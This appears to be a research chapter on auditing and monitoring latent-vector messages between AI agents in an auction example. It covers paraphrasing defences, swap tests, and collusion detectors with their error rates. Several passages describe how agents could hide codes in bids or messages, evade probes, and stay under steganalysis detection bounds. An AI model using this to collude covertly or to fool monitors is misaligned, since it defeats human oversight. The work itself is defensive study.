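A paraphraser that can read the hidden information might accidentally preserve it, so Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, call for one too weak to do so. Metere's filter strips invisible characters, sorts fields whose order has no meaning, replaces synonyms with a standard choice, and finally has a model rephrase the whole text. If that model is unavailable, the filter sends the text without rephrasing it. A host that relies on the rephrasing would want the filter to block the text instead.

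Rewriting works for text because a warden can judge whether two sentences mean the same thing without asking the receiver. For vectors there is no such independent standard. The natural definition is that M and M′ are equivalent if the receiver behaves the same way with either:

P(output | *x*, M) ≈ P(output | *x*, M′) for every prompt *x* it is likely to get.

A warden could replace each cache with an equivalent one, meaning one that the receiver responds to in the same way. This would remove codes that the receiver ignores and only an outside accomplice could read. For example, attention gives the same result whatever order the cache entries are stored in, provided each key keeps its encoded position, so shuffling the entries would erase a code hidden in their order without affecting the receiver. But if the bidder has learned to react to a code for "bid low", caches with and without that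 code are not equivalent, so the replacement would keep the code.

A host with a clean copy of the receiver's model could instead use that copy as the judge, keeping whatever affects the copy's output and scrambling the rest. This might remove a code trained into the bidder later, but not one built from features that the clean model also uses. The method may also be hard to carry out, because a small change to a vector can alter the receiver's output in ways that appear only on some prompts. Rewording text is easier because a good paraphraser has learned how to do it from a great deal of human writing.

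### Requiring text at chosen points

A text checkpoint avoids this problem by blocking the vectors entirely. The planner may reason in latent steps, but it has to write its strategy in words, and the bidder starts with a fresh context that contains only those words. The host must not also pass along the cache, because the bidder may then act on the cache while the log shows only the text, as can happen in the first version of Interlat.

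With a real checkpoint, the bidder receives only the planner's text. The planner may have reasons it does not write down, but they can reach the bidder only through the words it chose. A strategy of 100 tokens carries at most about 1,720 bits. People can search it, filters can scan it for secrets and hidden instructions, and someone can read it before declassifying it.

The main drawback of converting hidden states to text is the delay. Liao and colleagues compared latent and text handoffs in four-agent chains of Qwen3.5 models. In some layers, these models keep a running summary of fixed size, which the latent teams passed on with the KV cache. The latent teams wrote 53 to 80 per cent fewer tokens than the text teams and finished 1.16 to 2.78 times as fast. The effect on accuracy was less clear. Over three model sizes and six benchmarks, the latent team scored higher in eight comparisons,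 the text team scored higher in seven, and three were ties, with only 100 questions in each comparison. Text surely loses some detail, but the loss did not consistently lower scores on these tasks. The text teams wrote text at every handoff, so a system with a single text checkpoint would be slowed less.

The more serious objection is that text can hide a code. A checkpoint combined with a warden that rewrites every message removes most codes in wording. It should also stop senders from signaling by choosing among ordinary messages according to their hash, since rewording changes the hash. But the warden has to preserve the meaning, which can also carry a code. If the planner recommends opening at €612,000 to signal "bid low" and at €613,000 otherwise, an accurate paraphrase keeps the figure and therefore the hidden signal. The firm can round the opening price to the nearest €50,000, which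 weakens the strategy somewhat, but the planner could then use the size of the raises.

Each checkpoint takes time and still leaves such gaps, so it makes sense to place checkpoints where information passes to a wider audience. The planner and the agents that check its plan are all allowed to read the client's file, so exchanging caches among them exposes little confidential information. The bidder isn't allowed to read the file and acts in public, so a text step is worth the time at the handoff to the bidder.

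## Testing whether the receiver uses the message

Blocking a latent message or converting it to text takes time and may reduce accuracy, so a host needs to know which messages change what the receiver does. It can find out without reading the vectors by giving the bidder a different message, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the bids.

### Signalling and listening

Researchers ran into this problem earlier, when they trained small neural networks to invent their own signals. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) uses "positive signaling" for a message that depends on what the sender observes or does, and "positive listening" for a message that changes the receiver's behaviour. The paper showed that positive signaling can occur without positive listening.

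Lowe and colleagues trained two agents to play a game with new payoffs every round, in which each could send a free signal before both acted. After training, an agent's signal revealed part of what it would do next, which looked like communication. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every signal with a random one before the other agent saw it. In the simplest game, the mutual information between an agent's original signal and its own next action was about 0.20 in both versions. The signals were informative even when nobody could receive them because the same network layers produced the signal and the action. With separate networks, the figure fell to 0.03. When the signals did reach the other agent, changing them had practically no effect on its choice in 89 per cent of test games.

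With latent messages, positive signalling is almost guaranteed, because the planner computes its cache from the client's file. If a decoder can recover the price limit from the cache, then the cache contains the limit, but the bidder may not use it.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure influence by asking how the receiver would have acted if the sender had sent something else:

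influence = D( p(*a* | *m*, *s*) ‖ p(*a* | *s*) ), with p(*a* | *s*) = Σ p(*a* | *m̃*, *s*) p(*m̃*).

Here *a* is the receiver's action, *m* is the message it got, *s* is its situation, and *m̃* ranges over the messages the sender might have sent. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose the bidder would drop out with probability 0.9 after the planner's actual message, but 0.5 on average over the possible messages. The influence is then 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits.

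The situation *s* has to include the receiver's memory as well as its current observations. Otherwise, an earlier event that affected both agents could be mistaken for an effect of the message. For the bidder, this means holding its prompt and its own KV cache fixed.

### Swapping the message

The host saves everything the bidder's next action depends on: the model's weights, the prompt, the bidder's own cache and the sampling settings. It then intercepts the planner's message before the bidder reads it, substitutes another of the same shape, and lets the bidder continue. To test the next substitute, the host restores the saved state. Because the bidder picks tokens at random, the host repeats each version with several random seeds.

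| What the receiver gets instead | What the difference from the true message measures |
|---|---|
| No message | The total effect of having the channel |
| A mismatched message | The effect of content about this particular case |
| Zeros in the same shape | The effect of removing all content, plus any damage the zeros do |
| Random numbers with the same mean and variance | Whether the receiver reacts to the substitution at all |
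| A message the receiver made itself, with the same amount of computation | What a separate agent adds |
| A message the sender made after reading irrelevant facts in place of the secret | The effect of the secret |

The planner's message must be the only thing from the planner that changes. If the planner also leaves a note in the shared memory, the bidder reads that note in every version, and the test doesn't measure its effect. Zhang and Emu add two checks on the test itself. Every difference must disappear if the original message is put back or if the message is hidden from the receiver.

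A mismatched message is the most informative substitute because it is realistic. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, a large audit from August 2026, Cheng, Das and Ramnath shuffled caches in batches of twenty so that every question got another question's cache. The receiver still sees the same set of caches, and only the pairing changes. Strange-looking numbers therefore can't explain a drop in accuracy, as they could if the host used zeros or noise. Lowe and colleagues warned that a network may fail when its messages are set to zero, even if the messages never contained anything useful.

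Cheng, Das and Ramnath also show how easily a message can change the receiver's behaviour without conveying anything. They asked Qwen3-4B to review another model's answers to 200 questions. Without a message, the review increased the number of correct answers by one. When they placed 16 vectors encoding a signal from the other model in front of the reviewer's prompt, the number fell by 36. With shuffled signals or random vectors, it fell by 46. Most of the effect was therefore damage that any vectors would have done, although a comparison with no message alone would make the channel look highly influential. The reviewer often stopped giving its decision in the required form.

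Du and colleagues had already used mismatched messages to test Interlat. With Qwen2.5-7B, Interlat succeeded on 70 per cent of familiar household tasks, but on only 61 per cent when the message came from a different task and 62 per cent when there was no message. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real messages gave 66 per cent. But Interlat's training rewards sensitivity to mismatches, so these drops are weak evidence about whether other receivers use their messages. The two audits of 2026 tested LatentMAS, which needs no training.

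### A small effect made of two larger ones

Zhang and Emu split the effect of a message into two parts. If U is the average accuracy in each condition, then

U(true) − U(none) = [U(mismatched) − U(none)] + [U(true) − U(mismatched)].

The equation always holds, because U(mismatched) cancels out. The first bracket is the effect of receiving any message of this kind, and the second is what the right content adds. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the figures in percentage points were

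−1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17.

A cache about the wrong problem lowered the receiver's accuracy by six points, and the right content restored five of those points. These effects nearly cancel, so someone who compared accuracy only with and without the channel would conclude that it hardly mattered.

The right content did not have to come from another agent. The receiver's accuracy was 2 points higher with a message it had made itself than with the sender's message, and 1 point higher than with no message. The confidence interval for the 2-point difference includes zero, so the two kinds of message may be equally good.

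| Benchmark and model | Problems × runs | Overall effect | Any message | Right content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

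These samples are small. The overall effect of −1.00 is a net loss of three answers in 300, and the 10-point gain in the last row is four problems out of 40. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the 95 per cent intervals for both parts exclude zero. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, all the intervals include zero. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the interval for the 4B model's right-content effect runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points. The sign change between the two models on GSM8K may be noise. Zhang and Emu also tested whether any of the right-content effects on the two maths benchmarks was negligible, meaning within 1 point of zero, and could not establish this for any of them.

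### When only the sender has the facts

A receiver that can solve a problem alone may not use a good message. Cheng, Das and Ramnath therefore built a task that the receiver cannot solve alone. The sender reads four invented facts, each linking a random seven-letter name to a random seven-letter word. The receiver sees only the question of which of the four names, labelled A to D, goes with a given word, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

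With the true LatentMAS cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache made from irrelevant facts, it got 126, 122 and 117 right, which is about chance. With another question's cache, it got only 53 to 60 right, well below chance, because it was using the other question's list. In that condition, 64 to 65 per cent of its answers matched the letter that would have been correct for the other list, compared with 21 to 23 per cent when the cache held irrelevant facts. This is clear evidence that the receiver used the cache, and obtaining it did not require decoding any vectors.

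Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's phi-4 also got nearly everything right with the true cache, and Mistral-Nemo-12B got 84 to 86 per cent. The result for Qwen3-8B held when short paragraphs of prose replaced the lists. When the receiver had the facts in its own prompt, it scored 500 out of 500 even with a mismatched cache.

A LatentMAS cache also includes entries for the text that the sender read, so the facts may have travelled in those entries and not as "latent thoughts". When Cheng, Das and Ramnath passed on only the newest latent entries, accuracy fell to about 3.5 per cent, even with the true cache. This is not a clean test, because most of the receiver's outputs then contained no valid answer, but it does suggest that the planner's cache would give the bidder something close to a copy of the client's file, and not just conclusions drawn from it.

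The same test gave very different results for the two other systems.

| Correct answers, average of three runs (%) | True | Mismatched | Irrelevant facts | Zeros | Facts in the receiver's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100 | 11 | 24 | 2 | 100 |
| KVComm | 32 | 23 | 24 | 24 | 100 |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23 | 23 | 21 | 6 | 100 |

KVComm sent the cache from 11 of the model's 36 layers. The true cache beat the mismatched one by 7 to 11 points in every run, so some of the facts reached the receiver. Cheng, Das and Ramnath had chosen the layers using examples of the same task, which favoured KVComm, but it still recovered only about a tenth as much as LatentMAS.

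For Cache-to-Cache, the difference between the true and the mismatched cache was +2.0, +0.6 and −1.8 points in the three runs, so there was no detectable transfer. An auditor who had tried only zeros would have seen 23 per cent with the true cache against 6 with zeros, and might have concluded that the channel worked. Cache-to-Cache was designed for models that have both read the same input, so this comparison is a harsh test of it. The comparison also covers only one pair of models with the released weights, and three runs are too few to rule out transfer. A host should not treat the result as proof that the channel is safe, particularly if someone could retrain the sender or the fuser.

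### When the receiver can manage alone

Cheng, Das and Ramnath tested LatentMAS for equivalence on standard benchmarks, where both agents see the question. Showing equivalence requires more than failing to find a difference. They ran each condition five times on 500 questions and checked whether the data ruled out a difference of more than 2.8 points in either direction. They took that margin from the average gain over text that LatentMAS's designers had reported.

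All seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark passed the equivalence test. The true cache reliably beat the mismatched one in only one of them, Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, by 1.5 points. The true cache showed no advantage with Mistral-Nemo-12B either, but the results were too variable to establish equivalence. Only 7 of the 500 mismatched caches on GSM8K came from a problem with the same answer, so chance matches do not explain their good performance. The GSM8K problems came from the benchmark's training set, which the models may have memorised, but this does not seem to explain the result either. On 500 problems from the official test set, the true cache did 0.6 points worse than the mismatched one.

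| Accuracy with LatentMAS (%) | No cache | Zeros | Mismatched | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 92.4 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 90.8 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 95.6 | 95.8 | 88.1 | 88.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 96.6 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 96.6 |
| MedQA, Qwen3-8B | 64.2 | 60.5 | 74.8 | 75.2 |

MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, shows why the choice of substitute matters. Zeroing the cache cost 14.7 points, and mismatching it cost 0.4. The scores in between account for the rest:

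14.7 = 3.7 + 10.6 + 0.4.

The first term is damage from the zeros, since the receiver did better with no cache. The second is the benefit of having a proper cache from any question. Only the last term depends on having the cache for the right question. Part of the 10.6 points came from differences in format. Without a cache, 554 of 2,500 outputs contained no answer that the scoring program could read, compared with 34 with the true cache.

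The two audits agree more than their headline results suggest. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the unrounded averages in Cheng, Das and Ramnath's table give a total of −1.60, which splits into −3.12 and +1.52. The signs match Zhang and Emu's, but both parts are much smaller in magnitude. The audits used different problems. Cheng, Das and Ramnath's estimate is probably the better one because it uses 2,500 answers per condition, compared with Zhang and Emu's 300.

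### Putting the results to use

In the warehouse auction, the host can test whether the client's price limit affects the bids. It prepares two copies of the client's file that differ only in the limit, say €840,000 and €740,000, has the planner read each one, and gives the bidder each resulting cache in the same simulated auction. If the bids differ more between the two caches than between repeated runs with the same cache, the limit affected them. This tests noninterference as it is defined, and a clear difference refutes it, though no number of identical results can prove it.

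The host can then look for the part of the message responsible. Zhang and Emu describe a method that starts from a mismatched message and restores pieces of the true one, such as certain positions or layers. If L measures how strongly the receiver favours the correct answer, the contribution of a piece is

[L(piece restored) − L(mismatched)] / [L(true) − L(mismatched)].

A value near 1 means this piece restores nearly the whole effect. If restoring the entries for the client's file gave a value near 1, the firm would know that the bidder was using the file itself and not the planner's strategy.

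The benchmark results also suggest that some latent channels could be closed with little loss of accuracy. For Qwen3-4B, removing the cache raised accuracy by 1.6 points on GSM8K and 7.4 on ARC-Challenge. For Qwen3-8B, removing it changed accuracy on the same benchmarks by less than a point. On MedQA, however, removing the cache lowered accuracy by 11 points. Even then, if a mismatched cache works as well as the true one, the host might send the same cache every time, made from an invented question, so that it carries no information about anyone's secrets. The audit used a different mismatched cache for each question, so a host would have to check that a single fixed one works too.

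The bidder's situation is closer to the test with invented facts, because the bidder cannot work out the strategy alone and would have no advice if the channel were closed. The receivers in that test did just as well when they had the facts as text, which is encouraging for a text checkpoint. But the experimenters copied the facts into the prompt word for word, so the result shows only that text is enough if the sender includes the right facts.

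### Effects that the test can miss

Messages can change individual answers even when average accuracy stays about the same. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three copies of Qwen3-4B answer each question independently. One copy then reconsidered its answer, either without a message or after receiving one from another copy. They used LatentMAS's message-passing method, among others. On GSM8K, estimated accuracy over the whole benchmark differed by only 0.11 points with and without a message, because all three copies were right from the start on most problems. The results were very different when one of the two copies was right and the other wrong.

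| Receiver's final answer is correct, GSM8K | No message | LatentMAS message |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver was right, sender was wrong | 85 of 92 | 43 of 92 |
| Receiver was wrong, sender was right | 12 of 92 | 55 of 92 |

The gains and losses nearly cancel. Li and colleagues did not try mismatched messages, so some of the losses could have occurred simply because the message confused the receiver. Confusion is less likely to explain the gains, since a confused receiver would rarely reach the right answer to a maths problem. The receiver's instructions also affected the results. On MedQA, telling the receiver to check the message's claims step by step raised the share of right answers it kept from 33 to 78 per cent, but cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 70 to 44 per cent.

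Something similar happens within a single model that reasons in latent steps. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped these steps between different questions. In LLaMA 3 8B, accuracy barely changed, from 60.9 to 61.0 per cent, but 18 per cent of the answers changed. Some of those changes could be ordinary variation between runs. A host that cares about the stopping price should therefore measure it in each auction, as well as how often the bidder wins.

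Checking only the receiver's next word takes less computation than running the whole task, but it can overstate or miss a message's effect on the result. In Zhang and Emu's audit, some messages strongly changed the probabilities for the first word without improving accuracy, while on MATH-500 accuracy rose even in runs where those probabilities barely changed. Influence also tends to be intermittent. In the games studied by Jaques and colleagues, an agent's influence exceeded its own average in less than 10 per cent of time steps, and their short-term measures could not detect a message that takes several signals to complete.

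A rare code is even harder to catch. Suppose the planner's cache makes the bidder drop out early in one auction in a thousand. The chance that *n* randomly chosen test auctions all miss it is 0.999^*n*, so the host needs about 3,000 auctions for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one where it happens. The code would change the average success rate by at most 0.1 points, well within a margin of 2.8. If the code responds only to something that never occurs in the simulated auctions, such as a particular seller's name, no number of tests will reveal it.

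These tests require a host that can stop the agents, copy their state and run them again, so an outside reviewer who has only logs cannot do them. In a real auction, the seller has already reacted to the first set of bids, so the host cannot replay it and needs a simulated seller instead. The longer the auction runs after the swap, the more the result depends on how realistic the simulated seller is.

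The test covers only one receiver at a time. The bidder may ignore the price limit in the planner's cache and so pass every swap, but the limit is still in the cache. If the bidder forwards the limit to the clerk, the host has to test the clerk as well.

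## Detecting abnormal and harmful latent messages

A swap test runs the receiver several times for every message, which is too slow for a host whose agents exchange thousands of messages an hour. Such a host needs a faster detector that scores each message and picks out the few worth testing. The host can train a classifier on labelled examples of bad messages, or it can model normal traffic and flag whatever departs from it.

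### Bad examples or normal traffic

The usual classifier is a probe, a small model trained to recognise a property in another model's internal vectors. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on simulated committees in which some agents were told to collude, and combined the agents' scores into one score for the group. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to a blackjack game in which players shared card counts through coded public signals. For each of four models, the best way of combining the scores reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The probes transferred only partly to settings where agents colluded without being told to. A classifier may also miss attacks that differ from those in its training data.

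A detector that models normal traffic can be built without examples of harmful messages. AcMAS, a 2026 detector by Xu and colleagues, flags agents whose hidden states are too far from those of normal agents. It could in principle catch a previously unseen attack, but it will also flag unusual but harmless behaviour.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found the same flaw in the tests of both designs. Every colluding agent had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a detector could score well by recognising the instruction. They added agents that received the instruction and refused it. Their reconstruction of AcMAS flagged 88 per cent of the colluders, 85 per cent of the refusers, and 76 per cent of agents that coordinated privately for honest reasons. A probe built using the method of Rose and colleagues could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC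 0.46).

Adding refusers to the training data raised that figure to 1.00. But it fell to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman deleted the instruction and the private messages from the context and recomputed the hidden states, so the probe had mostly relied on the prompt. Another probe, trained on agents that had all received the same prompt and decided for themselves, kept an AUROC of 0.73 without the instruction, but it caught only 45 per cent of attempts at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

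These agents communicated in text while the probes read their hidden states, but the problem should be at least as bad for latent messages. If the planner reads an email containing instructions to leak the price limit, its cache will contain entries for the email whether or not it obeys.

Some harmful messages look normal. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced KV cache messages with versions that differed in one private fact. Each altered cache was a normal cache about slightly different facts, so the substitution could not be detected from the size of the numbers in the cache (AUROC 0.500) or by a classifier trained on labelled clean and altered messages.

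Wang and colleagues could detect the substitutions once they had something to compare the message with. In their set-up the sender also makes a public statement *c*, which the host turns into *k* factual questions *qᵢ* with expected answers *âᵢ*. A trained reader estimates how probable each answer is, given a compressed version f(*m*) of the cache:

Γ(*m*, *c*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ log p(*âᵢ* | f(*m*), *qᵢ*).

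The host raises an alarm if Γ falls below a threshold set on clean messages. With 16 questions, this caught 93.1 per cent of substitutions at a nominal false alarm rate of 5 per cent. The method suits cases where a planner announces one stopping price but sends a cache that implies another. It can't help when the sender has made no statement the host can check.

### Verifiable Latent Alignments

In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) present Verifiable Latent Alignments (VLA), a system that combines a model of normal messages with a measure of each message's effect on the receiver. In their set-up, the sender's last hidden state is converted to the size of an embedding and added to the receiver's input after its prompt. The receiver then scores every bid on a list.

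For each handoff, VLA writes a private record of the agents' hidden states, the latent message and the receiver's scores for the possible bids. The record has the same identifier as the public bid that follows, so the host can match messages to bids without relying on timing. Three layers of the monitor use these records.

**The anomaly layer** measures how far a message is from neutral ones sent in the same context *c*, meaning the same prompt, objective and version of the task:

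S₁(*x*, *c*) = (1/*m*) Σⱼ ((*xⱼ* − μⱼ) / σⱼ)².

*x* is the sender's message joined to the corresponding vector from the receiver, *m* is the number of entries in *x*, and μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of entry *j* in neutral traffic. An ordinary message scores about 1.

Averaging over all the entries makes changes to a few of them hard to detect. Suppose *x* has 2,048 independent, normally distributed entries, and a sender shifts ten of them by three standard deviations each. The expected score rises by 10 × 9 / 2,048, or 0.044. By chance, 5 per cent of honest messages score more than about 0.051 above the average, so a threshold set there would usually miss the altered message. The formula also treats each entry separately, so it misses messages whose entries are unusual only in combination.

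**The influence layer** compares the receiver's bids with a control. Let p be the probabilities of the possible bids *a* after the message, and q the probabilities in a matched run. VLA prefers a control in which the cartel instruction is present but the host blocks the message. If there is none, it uses a neutral message, and failing that, independent bidding. In an auction where colluders want low bids, the score is

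S₂ = max(0, E_q[*a*] − E_p[*a*]) + 5 D(p ‖ q),

where E is the expected bid and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, now in nats. Suppose the receiver would bid 120 credits with probability 0.8 and 100 otherwise, but after the message it bids 120 with probability only 0.3. The expected bid falls from 116 to 106, the divergence is 0.58, and S₂ is 10 + 2.9 = 12.9. The divergence term also catches messages that reshape the distribution without lowering the average. The weight of 5 is specific to this auction, since counting in cents would make the first term a hundred times as large and leave the second unchanged.

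**The feature layer** uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a vector from a few active features, here at most 16. Kaur and colleagues trained it on neutral messages. If *x̂* is the rebuilt vector and *fⱼ* is how often feature *j* is active in neutral traffic, then

S₃ = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / *m* + (number of active features never seen in neutral traffic) + (1/16) Σ log(1/*fⱼ*),

with the sum taken over the active features. The score rises when the network rebuilds the message badly or uses new or rare features to do so. Kaur and colleagues intend this layer as a help in interpreting alerts, and do not recommend it as a detector by itself.

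Each layer has a threshold Tᵢ at the 95th percentile of its scores on neutral messages. A message must exceed T₁ before S₂ counts, and T₂ before S₃ counts:

g₁ = [S₁ > T₁], g₂ = g₁ · [S₂ > T₂], g₃ = g₂ · [S₃ > T₃],

where a bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. To rank messages, VLA gives those that fail the anomaly gate a score below 1, those that fail the influence gate a score between 1 and 2, and so on. An odd but harmless message should therefore stop at the influence gate. The order has a cost, because a harmful message that looks normal stops at the anomaly gate, however strongly it changes the bids.

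### The auction experiments

Kaur and colleagues tested VLA in NandaTown, an open-source simulator of agent markets, and compared six matched conditions. Cartel members had instructions to keep bids low.

| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| Independent | The agents have no cartel instruction and send no latent message |
| Neutral | The latent channel carries ordinary information |
| Text collusion | The cartel coordinates in public text, and the latent message is neutral |
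| Latent collusion | The latent channel carries a code that favours the lowest bid |
| Neutral replacement | A neutral message from the same partner takes the code's place |
| Blocked | The sender has the cartel instruction, but its message does not arrive |

The next table shows results for senders and receivers from the same model family. The AUROCs cover text and latent collusion together. The last two columns compare latent collusion with independent bidding. A low bid is at most 5 credits above the base price.

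| Model | AUROC, gated | Anomaly layer alone | Influence layer alone | Feature layer alone | Low bids, points | Revenue, credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.994 | 0.782 | +61.5 | −11.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.988 | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.788 | +62.5 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.990 | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.750 | +56.2 | −12.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.994 | 0.781 | 0.790 | 0.803 | +16.7 | −0.6 |

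The gated score averaged 0.993, well above any single layer's score. Summing the three layers' scores without gates gave only 0.824. With Vicuna, the code hardly affected revenue, but the AUROC was as high as elsewhere, so the score does not measure how much damage a message does.

For pairs from different families, a trained adapter first converted the sender's vectors to the receiver's space. The average fell to 0.854 across twelve directed pairs and three kinds of adapter, and the kind of adapter made almost no difference.

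The attack was easy to detect because the code was a single fixed vector and the receiver was prompted to expect a private continuous state and infer the strategic intent. The AUROCs also combine two different problems. In text collusion the latent message is neutral, so 0.993 does not measure how well VLA finds bad latent messages. The influence layer also had matched controls for the messages it was scoring. A live host would have to produce these by running the receiver again without the message. That takes little computation when the receiver only scores a list of bids, but it could double the computation when the receiver writes a long plan.

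A further test used markets of 25, 50, 75 and 100 bidders, all running Qwen3-0.6B, with 10 or 20 per cent of them in the cartel. This time only latent collusion counted as bad. The gated AUROC was between 0.917 and 1.000, but the influence layer alone scored 1.000 in all eight settings, so the gates either made no difference or slightly worsened the result. The anomaly layer was at chance, 0.500, in the three settings with the fewest cartel members and reached only 0.667 in the other five.

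Part of that weakness may come from the scoring, which counted blocked messages as harmless. The anomaly layer examines the message the sender tried to send, even if the host withheld it, so a blocked code can look as strange as a delivered one. The influence layer compares a blocked handoff with a blocked control and should find no difference. The samples were also small, with two to twelve held-out handoffs per setting, each tested in four conditions.

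At 100 bidders, the monitor inspected at most 20 handoffs, or 0.2 per cent of the 9,900 possible ordered pairs. It could inspect so few because the experimenters had scheduled the cartel's handoffs and knew which pairs to check. A host that doesn't know who is in the cartel would have to inspect all latent traffic.

### Replacing suspect messages

VLA can also intervene. With access to the model's internals, the host reruns a suspect sender under a neutral prompt and uses the resulting bid and message, or replaces the message that a receiver is about to read. Without that access, it can only add instructions telling the agent to act independently and disregard private channels. Kaur and colleagues measured how far the receivers' bids returned to normal by

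R = 1 − D_after / D_before,

where D_before and D_after are the average distances between the receivers' bid probabilities and those in the neutral condition, without and with the intervention.

| Intervention | Change in low bids, points | Recovery R |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to suspected colluders | −2.0 | 12.4% |
| Instructions to all agents | −29.5 | 2.9% |
| Neutral reruns for a quarter of colluders, instructions for the rest | −16.2 | 34.7% |
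| Neutral reruns for half | −28.3 | 70.1% |
| Neutral reruns for three quarters | −39.0 | 93.0% |
| Neutral reruns for all | −47.3 | 100% |

The 100 per cent is true by construction, since the reruns supply the bids that define recovery, and Kaur and colleagues call it a sanity check. The partial figures are more useful, because a platform may host some agents itself and reach others only through prompts. Instructing all the agents made low bids much rarer but left the overall pattern of bids almost as far from normal as before, so a host that tracked only low bids would have overestimated how well the instructions worked.

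In the warehouse auction, a neutral rerun would remove whatever the planner had learned from the client's file, including the advice the bidder needs. The host can accept that loss when a message is harmful, but not for many false alarms.

### When bad messages are rare

How many alerts are false depends mostly on how rare bad messages are. Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is bad, and a detector catches 90 per cent of bad messages and flags 5 per cent of good ones. Out of 100,000 messages, it catches 90 of the 100 bad ones and flags 4,995 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 alerts are right, or 1.8 per cent. In general, if *b* is the share of bad messages, *t* the share of those that the detector catches and α the share of good messages that it flags,

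P(bad | alert) = *tb* / (*tb* + α(1 − *b*)).

For half of the alerts to be right in this example, α would have to be about 0.09 per cent. The same formula can be applied to the measured detectors, although Mohsin and Rahman scored whole discussions, not single messages.

| Detector | Bad cases caught | Good cases flagged | Correct alerts, if 1 in 1,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, looser threshold | 93.1% | 5.07% | 1.8% |
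| Wang and colleagues, stricter threshold | 83.9% | 0.93% | 8% |
| Mohsin and Rahman, probe trained with refusers | 86% | 1% | 8% |
| The same probe, stricter threshold | 70% | 0.1% | 41% |
| Mohsin and Rahman, probe trained on free choices | 45% | 1% | 4% |

The 41 per cent is the best figure here, but that probe mostly detects the instruction. Kaur and colleagues report only AUROC, which doesn't show any of this because it averages over all thresholds, including ones no host would use. If the errors of VLA's three layers were independent, thresholds at the 95th percentile would let through 0.05³ of the good messages, or 1 in 8,000. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since the anomaly and feature layers use the same vector.

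Thresholds also go out of date. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their probe between committee votes and code review, a threshold set for 1 per cent false alarms produced 2.5 per cent in one direction and 4.0 per cent in the other, although the probe still ranked cases almost perfectly. In a different test, they fine-tuned a collusive goal into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. The probe separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995, but at the old threshold it also flagged 21 to 28 per cent of the harmless groups. The host can correct this by resetting the threshold on recent traffic that it knows is honest.

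A host can also run a swap test on each flagged message. If the swap test had the same error rates as the detector in the first example, and its errors were independent of the detector's, about 81 bad messages and 250 good ones would still be flagged, so roughly one in four of the remaining alerts would be correct.

### Senders that adapt

In the tests so far, the harmful messages did not adapt to the detector. When Mohsin and Rahman warned their agents that a detector was reading their internal states, its recall fell from 87 to 71 per cent. When they also told the colluding agents to evade it, recall fell to 55 per cent. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss, but these agents were only prompted, and training them against the detector could reduce recall further.

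Theory sets a limit on any detector. Christian Cachin, a cryptographer, proposed measuring the security of a hidden message by the divergence between normal messages, with distribution P, and altered ones, with distribution Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*m*) ln(P(*m*) / Q(*m*)) ≤ ε.

If ε is zero, the two kinds of message are statistically identical. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, spells out what follows for a detector that flags a share α of normal messages. It can catch at most

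α + √(ε/2)

of the altered ones. The two distributions can't differ by more than √(ε/2) in the probability of any event, a result known as Pinsker's inequality, and "the detector raises an alarm" is one such event. If ε is 0.005 nats and α is 1 per cent, no detector can catch more than 6 per cent, however much computation it uses.

Over many messages, small traces add up. Suppose normal messages fall into four equally common types, and a code uses two of them, one for 0 and one for 1. The sender alters a secret fraction β of its *n* messages, so each of those two types now occurs with probability (1 + β)/4 and each of the others with (1 − β)/4. The divergence per message is

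−½ ln(1 − β²) ≈ β²/2.

If the messages are independent, the total is *n*β²/2. To keep that below ε, the sender can alter at most

β*n* = √(2ε*n*)

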